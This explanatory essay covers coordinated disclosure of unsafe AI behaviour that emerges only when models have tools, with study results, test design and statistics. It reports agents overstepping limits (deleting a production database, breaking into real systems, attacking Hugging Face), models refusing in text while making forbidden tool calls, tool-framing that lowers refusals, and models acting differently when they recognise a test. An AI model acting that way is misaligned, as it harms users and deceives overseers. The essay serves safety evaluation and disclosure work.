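# Disclosing unsafe AI behaviour that appears only when a model has certain tools

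## What these behaviours are and how software flaws are disclosed

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by searching files, sending mail, running code or browsing the web. Some models that behave safely in conversation behave unsafely once they have such tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in a controlled financial-transaction setting with fixed rules, which made any breach unambiguous. Models that kept to the rules when they could only write text broke them when they had tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) cites two earlier findings, that access to web retrieval can increase harmful outputs and that chat models trained to behave safely can become less safe as browser agents. These two results do not show that every model changes in this way.

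A model may send confidential files to outsiders when it has a mail tool but not when it runs in a chat window. Whoever finds such a behaviour therefore has to state the configuration, meaning everything that determines how the model runs in a given place, and has to reach the people who run that configuration. If the report names only the model, the developer's staff may test it in a chat window, see nothing wrong and close the case, while a company that runs the model with a mail tool never hears about the problem.

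Existing reporting forms make this mistake easy. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a single name such as Claude covers several families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. To repair a problem, developers need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the location. Most forms include only a field for the model's name, or leave the other details to free-text boxes. Even the developers' list has no separate entry for tools and permissions, which may matter most when a behaviour depends on them.

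### The parts of a deployed system

Published lists of an agent's parts differ slightly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, lists the language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The law firm Reed Smith includes permissions in its summary of that guidance. *What is a Baseline?*, from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists the model, tools, instructions and memory. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions.

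For disclosure, the useful way to divide the system is by who can change what.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to use a tool | The developer, which trained it |
| Instructions | Set the task and its limits | The deployer writes the standing instructions; the user adds requests |
| Tools | Let the model act: mail, files, code, a browser | The deployer chooses them; users sometimes connect their own accounts |
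| Permissions | Fix what each tool may touch, and on whose authority | The deployer, within what the user or an administrator grants |
| Harness | Carries out the model's requests and decides which need approval | The developer if it sells a finished agent, otherwise the deployer |
| Safeguards | Block harmful requests or actions through filters, classifiers and approval steps | The developer for those around the model, the deployer for those in the product |

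The deployer is the organisation that puts a model into a product or workflow. It may also be the developer, in which case one firm has both roles in the table. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the deployer can change everything listed in the table, including the model. Memory and outside data are also part of the configuration because they change what the model reads before it acts.

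In commercial use, usually no single party controls every layer of the system. A deployer cannot retrain a model that it rents, and the developer may not know which permissions a customer has given the model. People outside the field tend to overlook the harness, but Help Net Security points out that it becomes the security boundary when no person checks each step. Two products can therefore run the same model but handle its request to delete a file in completely different ways.

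### Flaw, vulnerability, incident and near-miss

*Flaw* is the broadest of the four words. Longpre and colleagues define flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not have harmed anyone yet, and it need not involve an attacker. For example, an assistant has a flaw if it deletes real appointments when its user asks it to tidy a calendar.

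A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The same assistant has a vulnerability if it obeys commands that a stranger has written into a meeting invitation. Some security bodies use the word for anything that could lead to a breach of security policy, but the narrower sense is useful here because it separates these flaws from the many tool-dependent behaviours that need no attacker. A technically secure system can still do harm through unintended actions, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains in its account of plans at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that accepts only vulnerability reports may therefore reject a report of the calendar case.

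An *incident* is a real event in which a flaw led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes one from May 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software to automotive businesses. An agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation.

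A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. PocketOS would have had a near-miss if the harness had asked for confirmation and an employee had refused. In a more everyday case, a receptionist sees that an assistant is about to cancel a clinic's bookings and stops it in time. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that US agencies defined near-misses in guidance of October 2026, along with a special category of "control incident" for agents that exceed their operator's limits uninstructed. Near-misses are worth reporting because the model's behaviour can be the same as in an incident, and the difference can be a permission or an alert member of staff.

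### How software flaws are disclosed

Software security has long dealt with a related problem. The person who finds a flaw often cannot fix it, and the people it endangers often do not know it exists. The field handles this through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such cases for many years, describes CVD in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* as a process for reducing attackers' advantage while others deal with the vulnerability. Participants keep asking what they should do with what they know, who else needs to know what, and when. The process ends when they have nothing left to do and nobody else needs to be told.

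Two simpler rules have had defenders. One is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything at once, including a working demonstration, often without first telling the vendor (the maker of the product). CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* gives the argument for it, which is that customers learn about problems in products they own, can demand action and can buy more wisely next time. But if no fix exists, the information helps attackers much more than customers.

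The opposite rule is to tell nobody. The case for it is that many vulnerabilities are never exploited and that vendors dislike a long public list of their mistakes. But secrecy only works if nobody else finds the same flaw, which the finder can't control. It also leaves users unable to protect themselves and removes much of the pressure on the vendor. A rule of silence also tends to produce the uncoordinated publication it was meant to prevent. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* notes from experience that finders often feel they must go public to force a repair when they have no responsible way to publish.

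CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* cites research at Carnegie Mellon that found neither extreme socially optimal. CERT/CC coordinates disclosures and is based at the same university, so it is not a neutral judge, but the case against each extreme is sound without that research.

The middle course starts with a private report, which gives the details to someone who can act on them without also giving them to attackers. The vendor needs a public policy that states where to send reports, what to include and which kinds of testing are off limits. The most recent official advice is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners. They suggest that vendors consider anonymous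 reports and offer "safe harbor", a promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to sue over it. Researchers have faced threats for this work, and fear may stop some from reporting what they find.

Next the vendor acknowledges the report. CISA and its partners give two to three business days as an example of a suitable time limit. Acknowledgement matters because a finder who hears nothing cannot tell whether the vendor is busy or indifferent, and may publish the flaw. The agencies also advise vendors to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

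The next step is triage, in which staff decide whether the report is correct and how urgent it is. Some reports have too little detail for anyone to reproduce the problem, some describe a problem the vendor already knows about, and there can still be more valid reports than engineers have time to handle. CISA and its partners warn that staff assessing the risk should not assume customers have put the recommended protections in place, a warning that applies well beyond software.

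The vendor then develops a fix, which may be a patch that replaces the faulty code or a mitigation, such as a changed setting that removes the danger while the fault remains. The agencies advise vendors to share the fix with the finder, who can check whether it solves the reported problem. They also want engineers to search for other examples of the same class of mistake, since a narrow repair can leave similar flaws in place.

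While this goes on, the parties keep the details from the public for an agreed period, called the embargo. Its length is the most contested part of the process. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It publishes sooner if there is evidence of attacks, and later if the repair requires changes to a technical standard. CERT/CC argues that 45 days is already hard for a large organisation and that a shorter limit would not realistically help. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, allows 90 days. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team adds 30 days for users to install the fix (Willis, 2025). The 90-day limit is still in use, as the team's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, lists reports of 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

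Two experienced bodies thus set deadlines that differ by a factor of two, which suggests that the number is a convention and not the result of a calculation. A deadline is effective because it exists and the vendor cannot extend it alone. A longer deadline is not automatically safer. CISA and its partners note that attackers may find the flaw independently during a long embargo, and that every additional participant makes a leak more likely.

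The embargo ends with a public advisory that identifies the affected products and versions, the cause, the severity, any known attacks and the remedy. The advisory also carries a CVE number, a standard identifier for the vulnerability. Vendors sometimes make a "silent fix", repairing the fault without mentioning it in the release notes, and users are then far less likely to install the new version because they do not know they need it. The agencies therefore want advisories to be free and available without a login.

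Even after a good advisory, a machine stays vulnerable until somebody updates it. Willis describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its component have not yet put it into their own products. To narrow this gap, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but not the technical details. This warns downstream companies about the vulnerability while giving attackers little they can use. Firms that build products on another firm's model are in much the same position as these downstream companies.

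The operator of an online service can fix a fault on its own machines without users having to install anything. CERT/CC counts such cases as coordinated disclosure but notes that they become public less often. Many people use AI models through online services like these.

A coordinator steps in when a finder and a vendor cannot handle a case alone. CERT/CC lists typical reasons, including that several vendors may be affected, a vendor does not reply, or the two sides disagree about whether the vulnerability exists or how serious it is. If eight organisations write to one another in pairs, they have 28 lines of communication to keep consistent and secret, which a coordinator reduces to eight. A coordinator can also synchronise publication, since the first vendor to publish may otherwise expose the other vendors' customers. The stated goal in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*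 is for the agency, the vendors and the finder to disclose simultaneously.

### From software to AI agents

The comparison with software is imperfect for three reasons. First, developers usually cannot patch one behaviour without affecting the rest of the model. Second, the behaviour may occur only some of the time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop worried about systems that give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Third, several firms share responsibility for one system, often without a contract that specifies who must notify whom. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore ask finders to supply details of the system and, for flaws in a model's outputs, figures on how often the bad output appears.

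Before contacting the developer, an evaluator tests whether the behaviour really depends on the tools. How confidently they can answer depends on their access to the model's weights, logs and settings. The evaluator then classifies the finding, writes the report, tells the developer and helps to coordinate a fix. Reports to regulators, notices to users and other affected people, and publication normally come after that. If the behaviour is already doing harm, the people at risk need a warning before the fix is ready.

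## Testing whether a behaviour depends on the tools

An evaluator tests whether a behaviour depends on tools by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the tools, keeping everything else equal. Keeping everything else equal is hard because removing the tools often also changes the instructions, the wording of the tasks and the scoring method, any of which can change the results.

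In an invented example, a company rents a language model from a developer and builds a mail assistant for its staff. The assistant has a search tool, which finds files and old messages, and a send tool, which sends mail from the employee's account. The company's standing instructions forbid sending anything from a file marked confidential to an address outside the company. An employee asks the assistant to send a customer "the latest figures", and it sends an internal price list marked confidential. When she tries the same request in a chat window, the model leaves the price list out. One message and one chat are weak evidence that the behaviour depends on the tools, because the model might act differently on a second attempt in either place, so an evaluator sets up a proper test.

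### Fixing the model, the rule and the tasks

The evaluator first makes sure that the same model answers in both groups of runs being compared. A different model can answer without anyone noticing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) collected 62,808 records from six models and had to discard 2,000 of them because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered in place of Gemini 3 Pro. The evaluator should therefore save the full configuration of every run, including the exact model version and the temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is. Outside evaluators may be unable to see or control parts of the configuration, depending on their access.

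The rule has to be precise enough for a program to check. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley used a simulated bank that limited each transfer to 1,000 dollars and banned splitting larger sums. For the invented mail assistant, the program checks whether a message has a recipient outside the company and contains material from a file marked confidential. With a vaguer rule against "inappropriate sharing", two reviewers could score the same message differently.

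The evaluator then writes 200 ordinary office tasks before seeing any results. Each task involves an outside recipient and gives the model access to a confidential file, but the evaluator never asks for that file.

The text-only arm must also give the model a chance to break the rule. The evaluator pastes into the prompt the files that the search tool would have returned and asks the model to write the complete message, including the recipient and any attachments. The model can then fail by putting a confidential price into a message addressed to a customer. Asking the model whether sending the price list is acceptable would make the text-only arm look much safer than a tool arm that asks for an action, even if the tools had no effect. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that, across eight models, refusals rose from 52% to 88% when requests for help with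 misconduct were reworded as questions about whether the misconduct was acceptable.

### What happened when researchers added tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley wrote 250 requests for money transfers, in five sets of 50. They gave each request to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in three set-ups, for a total of 1,500 runs. In the first set-up, the model could only write text. In the second, it had a transfer tool, and the simulated bank let forbidden transfers through. In the third, it had the same tool, but the bank blocked forbidden transfers. The table shows the share of runs in which each model broke the rules. In the text-only set-up, this meant writing something that violated them, and in the other two it meant attempting or completing a forbidden transfer.

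| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Ambiguous wording | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The paper's abstract reports perfect compliance in text for both models, but only Llama achieved this. Mistral broke the rules in text under three of the five conditions, and its violation rate for emergencies was the same with and without tools. The 85% figure is Llama's result for ambiguous requests.

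Some of the difference comes from the design, because no transfer could happen in the text-only set-up. The researchers were comparing what a model wrote without a tool with what it did when it had one. They also describe the requests as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use. Still, Llama's change from 0% to 63% on plain requests is hard to explain by scoring alone. The experiment is good evidence that tools can make a large difference to some models, but poor evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

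Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, that Yu and colleagues' experiment had no condition in which the model could see the tools but was told to answer in words. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to act through it.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the effect of tools by adding one component at a time. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of tests for agents, and left the text of each request unchanged. Instructions that addressed the model as an agent, without any tools, changed refusal rates by only −2.4 to +8.2 percentage points. When the researchers showed the models the relevant tools but told them to reply conversationally, refusal rates fell in all eight, by 6.4 to 38.9 points. With an explicit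 instruction to call the tool, the total fall was 15.5 to 84.4 points. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 10%, while Gemma 4 12B's fell from 94% to 78%.

This is the best evidence of the group that the tools themselves matter, because the requests stayed the same and the effect appeared in every model. However, a second language model judged the replies in the text conditions, while a program checked for tool calls in the others, so some of the fall may come from the different scoring methods.

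The same stepwise method works for the invented mail assistant. Besides the two main arms, the evaluator can run the tasks with only the search tool, with only the send tool, and with the assistant's instructions but no tools. If the violations appear when the model has only the send tool and the files are still in the prompt, the ability to act is probably involved. If they appear only when the model has the search tool, it may be overlooking the confidential marking in the search results. The two problems would need different fixes.

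Another useful test condition gives the model an irrelevant tool, such as one that reports the date. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) used this kind of control in a study of how models describe their own state, comparing a tool whose description promised relief with a plain status check. The tool that promised relief produced larger changes in all four models, so tool use alone could not explain the result.

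Each extra arm needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose the model breaks the rule nine times in 200 runs with both tools and three times in 200 with search only. The first rate is three times the second, but if the true rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 14% of the time. To distinguish true rates of 4.5% and 1.5% reliably, the evaluator needs roughly 500 runs in each arm.

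### Words, attempts and completed actions

In the runs with tools, the evaluator should record what the model wrote, which tool calls it attempted and which succeeded, because a model can refuse in text and still make the call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested six commercial and open models on tasks in six regulated fields, using simulated tools that exposed sensitive records, and analysed 17,420 runs. When GPT-5.2 had instructions that encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 text refusals (79%) came with a forbidden tool call in the same run. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the proportion was 7%. Most of the requests used known techniques for getting around safety training, so these figures describe hostile use rather than ordinary office work.

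Instructing the six models to check for authorisation before any tool call helped all of them, but in 219 runs a model still refused in text but also made a forbidden call. An evaluator who reads only the final replies would count all of these runs as safe.

Attempt and completion rates can also differ. With arithmetic problems, Yu and colleagues found that Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs where the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs where the bank did not block them. They attribute the gap partly to enforcement, but blocking cannot explain the lower figure, which comes from runs without enforcement. It is better to measure both rates in the same runs by logging each attempt before the harness allows or blocks it.

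Cartagena and Teixeira compared runs in which a monitoring layer blocked forbidden calls with runs in which nothing did, and found no detectable difference in how often the models attempted such calls. With their sample, they could have missed a difference smaller than 10 to 13 points. Blocking did reduce the amount of personal data in the models' replies. If an evaluator counts only completed violations, a good filter will make a model look well behaved, and the violations will reappear when someone runs the model without the filter.

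A low count of forbidden calls can also mean that a model hardly used its tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of its runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one tool call, the share with no forbidden call ranged from 11% to 24% across all six models.

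I would not read the narrower range as the true one.

The narrower count excludes runs in which the model did not use the tools. Some of those runs may show safe behaviour, because the model recognised an improper request, but in others the model may have misunderstood the task. The evaluator should report both figures and explain why the tools went unused. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, made a similar request when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of the gpt-oss models, asking the company to specify which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of capability (METR, 2025). The distinction matters because a model too weak to find the confidential file cannot leak it, but a more capable successor might.

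### When the test changes and the behaviour does not

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a 2026 paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports an experiment with 1,040 matched pairs of harmful requests in 13 categories. One request in each pair stated its aim directly, and the other expressed the same aim as operations with tools. With the tool version, refusals fell from 85.2% to 45.0% for GPT-OSS-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate language model judged that the two requests had the same meaning in at least 98.9% of cases.

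Pairing is a strong design because each request serves as its own comparison. But paired requests can share an aim and differ in wording, and in the misconduct experiment a change of wording could move refusals by 36 points without any tools. The ICML result therefore shows that models refuse less when a request takes the form of tool operations, but not how much of that drop would remain if the wording stayed the same. Rodríguez and colleagues come closer to answering that question.

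Gringras found much smaller effects. He asked six models questions from four sets of safety tests, both directly and through three harnesses, which the paper calls scaffolds. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gringras kept 60,112 of the 62,808 records after exclusions. One harness let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and another called the model a second time to criticise its first answer. Each of these two harnesses lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences within 2 points as practically equivalent.

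The remaining harness, called map-reduce, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It divides a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and combines the answers. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and dividing them usually removed the answer options. The separate calls then answered a different kind of question from those in the original test.

To measure the effect of the missing options, Gringras restored them and repeated 200 questions with five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The question format seems to account for much of the loss in most of these models. The exact share is uncertain because restoring the options also changed the prompts, and Gringras accepts that the experiment cannot separate the effect of format from that of reasoning.

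These small effects are consistent with the large ones Yu and colleagues found, because the tools were so different. Gringras gave the model a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the text of the question. The model could not send anything, pay anyone or delete a file, and its score depended on its answer to a question. The study is good evidence that a harness does not necessarily make a model less safe, but it provides little evidence about a model with a working mail account.

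The four studies are compatible with two conclusions. Tools that allow consequential actions can change what a model does, sometimes greatly. Changing the question, the scorer or the request can also produce a similar-looking difference when the model's behaviour has not meaningfully changed. An evaluator has to rule out these other causes before reporting that the tools changed the model's behaviour.

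### What nine violations in 200 runs mean

In the invented example, the evaluator runs each of the 200 tasks once in each arm. The mail assistant's model never breaks the rule in the text-only runs, but breaks it in nine of the runs with search and send tools (4.5%). A dummy mail server accepts all nine messages without letting them leave the test environment, so every attempt is also a completed violation.

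The evaluator reads the nine messages before calculating anything, because scoring programs make mistakes. When Cartagena and Teixeira ran legitimate tasks as a check, their program flagged 3.8% of them as violations. At that rate, 200 runs would produce seven or eight false alarms, almost enough to account for all nine. Suppose all nine violations turn out to be genuine.

If a model commits no violations in 200 runs, the upper bound on its true violation rate is about 1.5% at 95% confidence. If it broke the rule in a proportion p of such tasks, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same bound. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate of 1.5% would mean 150 violations a day, so 200 clean runs are not much reassurance for a large deployment.

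For the nine violations, Wilson's method, which works well for small proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 8.3%. The more cautious Clopper-Pearson method, which Cartagena and Teixeira used, gives about 2.1% to 8.4%. The choice makes little difference here, but the report should name the method so that others can repeat the calculation.

Fisher's exact test can show whether chance plausibly explains the difference between the two arms. If the tools made no difference, the nine violations would be scattered at random among the 400 runs, and each would have about an even chance of falling in either arm. The probability that all nine would fall in the tool arm is about 0.0018. Doubling this to allow for an equally extreme result in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.004, which makes chance a poor explanation for the difference.

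Fisher's test treats the arms as unrelated, although both contain the same 200 tasks. McNemar's test uses the pairing. As *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) explains in its analysis of refusals, the test counts only the prompts whose outcome changes between conditions. In the mail example, nine tasks changed from compliance to violation and none changed the other way. The p-value is the probability that nine fair coin tosses all land on the same side, which is again about 0.004.

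Both tests assume that the tasks are independent. If the evaluator had written 20 tasks and run each ten times, all nine violations might have come from a single task, and the evaluator would have found only one bad task in 20. Cartagena and Teixeira faced this problem because they ran every configuration three times. They repeated their analysis with one randomly chosen run from each, and 13 of their 16 significant comparisons remained significant. Repeated runs are still useful for learning whether the model fails a task always or only occasionally, which the developer will need to know to reproduce the problem. The evaluator can find this out by running each of the nine failed tasks another 20 times.

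The interval can also be used to estimate the number of violations per day. If the assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day like those in the test, rates of 2.4% to 8.3% imply 240 to 830 violations. But every test task had an outside recipient and a confidential file within reach, which is not true of most office mail. If only 200 of the 10,000 tasks (one in 50) are like this, the company should expect about 5 to 17 violations a day.

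The extrapolation also fails if the live system differs from the tested one. A confirmation step before sending would stop some of the messages, and a new model version could raise or lower the rate. The interval accounts only for random variation in the 200 runs. The error from tasks that are unrepresentative of real work may well be larger.

### Pooling, tuning and models that recognise a test

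Averaging results from several models can hide the behaviour. On the sycophancy questions, Gringras found that the map-reduce harness changed the combined score by only 0.4 points, even though Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better. If the evaluator in the mail example tested three models and only one of them leaked files, a pooled rate of 1.5% would understate the problem for that model's users and overstate it for users of the other two.

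Opposing effects can also cancel out within one system. In *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one model plans the work and passes it to another. For a GPT model, the overall effect on unsafe behaviour was close to zero because rewording the request increased it, while more frequent refusals by the planning model reduced it. Each of these effects was larger than the overall effect. They recommend reporting the components separately before blaming the arrangement as a whole.

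Tuning is harder to avoid because looking for failures is part of an evaluator's job. An evaluator who rewrites a scenario until the model fails has shown that the failure can happen, which may be worth reporting. But the failure rate in that scenario can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is, because the evaluator chose the scenario for producing the failure. Trying many variants also produces false discoveries. With 20 independent comparisons and a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one spurious result can be as high as 64%.

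The remedy is to explore on one set of tasks and measure on another. The evaluator first finds out roughly what triggers the leak, then writes down the rule, the number of runs and the method of analysis. They then test the model on fresh tasks without altering those tasks. Gringras registered the main hypotheses publicly before collecting data and listed every later departure from the plan. An evaluator at a company can get most of the benefit by putting the plan in a dated file and having a colleague keep it. The report should also state how many scenarios the evaluator tried and dropped.

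A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that in one condition models refused 54.0% of the time when their later reasoning treated the task as a test and 32.9% when it did not. This is an association, and the paper notes that the runs in the two groups may differ in other ways. The 21-point gap is still larger than many of the effects evaluators try to measure.

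Test recognition distorts the comparison most when it affects one arm more than the other. For example, a simulated mailbox full of messages from "Test User" could make the model more careful in the tool arm and hide a real problem. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using realistic names, dates and file contents. Where the model's reasoning is visible, they can also count the runs in which it mentions a test and report the results with and without those runs. Excluding them doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

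### Having someone else reproduce the result

Before the finding goes to the developer, someone who did not design the test should repeat it using the saved configuration, tasks and scoring program. They should also write new tasks to the same description. Repeating the original tasks can reveal a mistake in the set-up, while new tasks show whether the finding depends on the first evaluator's wording.

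These tests often cost less than people expect. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about 120 dollars in fees for their whole experiment, and they published the code and scored data. Gringras wants another team to build its own version of his test software with a different model, because Claude Opus 4.6 did much of the work of building the original and was also one of the six models tested. Excluding Opus from the analysis reduced the loss from map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, but subtler advantages could remain in how the software formats prompts or reads answers.

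A replication can succeed without producing the same number of violations. If the mail assistant's true rate is 4.5%, a second set of 200 runs will usually contain between 4 and 15 violations, so a colleague who finds five has supported the original result. At that rate, the probability of finding none is about one in 10,000. If the colleague does find none, the two evaluators should compare their saved configurations, starting with the model version and any safeguard that the developer has changed since the first test.

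## What access to weights, logs and settings changes

When two evaluators get different results, they can compare their configurations only as far as each can see their own. A customer of a finished product sees only the request and the reply. The developer can look up the exact model version, the standing instructions, the filters around the model and the record of each tool call. Most finders have a level of access between these two, which limits the claims they can support.

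The table describes five kinds of access, and the counts in its last column are invented. A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. A finder may have one kind of access without the others. For example, someone who has downloaded a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run it as often as they like but cannot see anyone else's logs.

| Access | What a finder can establish | What stays unknown | What the report may claim |
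|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the finished product behaves, and how often | The model version, the hidden instructions and which part failed | "On these dates, this product did this in 9 of 200 attempts" |
| Programming interface, with the tester's own tools | Whether tools change the behaviour, and which tool calls reach the harness | Whether the developer's filters stopped other attempts, and what happens in other firms' harnesses | "With these tools and instructions, this service attempted the action in 9 of 200 runs" |
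| Developer's settings, with safeguards off | What the model attempts when nothing blocks it, and how much the safeguards stop | How often the behaviour occurs in real use | "The model attempted this in 30 of 200 runs without safeguards, and 9 attempts got through with them on" |
| Logs and transcripts | What happened in real use, when it began and whom it touched | What the model would have done in other circumstances, and anything nobody recorded | "This happened in these recorded sessions" |
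| Full weights | How the model behaves with any instructions, tools or further training, and what happens inside it | How hosted products built on the model behave, and how often the behaviour occurs in real use | "The model in this file, run with these settings, did this in 9 of 200 runs" |

In the invented mail example, the evaluator works for the company that rents the model. The evaluator chose the tools and logged every attempted call, so they can report nine attempts in 200 runs. They do not know whether the developer runs its own filter. If it does, the filter may have stopped further attempts, and a customer with a weaker filter could see a higher rate. The person who receives the price list can produce the message and its date, but may not know that an AI system sent it.

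### Telling which part failed

Suppose the assistant sends the confidential price list. The model may have selected that file, or it may have selected the public list and the harness attached a file with a similar name. In either case, a filter on outgoing mail may also have failed to stop the message. The recipient gets the same attachment whichever part failed, but each fault needs a different repair.

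A safe result is just as hard to interpret from outside. If no message goes out, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked its reply, or the harness may have held the message for approval. A refusal would probably carry over to another company's product built on the same model, while a filter or approval step protects only the products that have one.

One way to separate these possibilities is to run a model with and without its filters. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) with the American models it compared to that Chinese open-weight model. CAISI switched the filters off to measure capability, so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do, and used the public's filters to measure security. It left the models' trained refusals in place throughout. Ordinary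 customers can't make this comparison because they can't switch off the developer's filters.

The choice of filter can change the outcome. After Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations run without the usual filters, Anthropic checked which safeguards would have stopped them. The filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three main incidents, while those in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two. An outsider who saw only the results in the coding product could easily have thought the model had behaved well when a filter had stopped it.

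Developers can make the opposite mistake and test the model without the system around it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current testing concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks behaviour that arises when models, users and their surroundings interact. If the mail assistant's harness picks the wrong attachment, the developer could test the model alone for weeks without finding the fault.

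Logs settle many of these questions because they record the model's tool calls and what the harness did. They are weaker evidence of why the model acted. Anthropic first concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. Reading the transcripts alone would not have cast doubt on this explanation, but Anthropic also re-ran the models from points in the transcripts after editing the evidence they saw. One model's behaviour barely changed when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, although the model stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

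### The case for deeper access, and the reasons against it

The current argument for letting auditors do more than query a model goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access shows an auditor only the system's outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity. They can then run stronger attacks, study more closely how the model reaches its output, and train it further to see what it can be made to do. This matters most for rare behaviours, because an auditor with the weights can search for the conditions that trigger a violation instead of waiting for one to occur.

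*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks which situations justify more. It argues that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, that the method works on any kind of model, and that it avoids some of the risks of giving auditors more access. The paper also describes black-box results as faithful to how the system would behave in practice. For behaviour that depends on tools, this is true only if the auditor queries the system people actually use.

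Neither paper treats outputs alone as enough for every purpose, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. For the mail assistant, logs or a run with the developer's filters off might be more useful to request than the weights. The logs would show how many confidential files had already left the company, and the run would show how much the filters were hiding.

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Retraining a model without parts of that data would reveal still more about the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests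 narrower investigations first so that the public gets the basic facts sooner.

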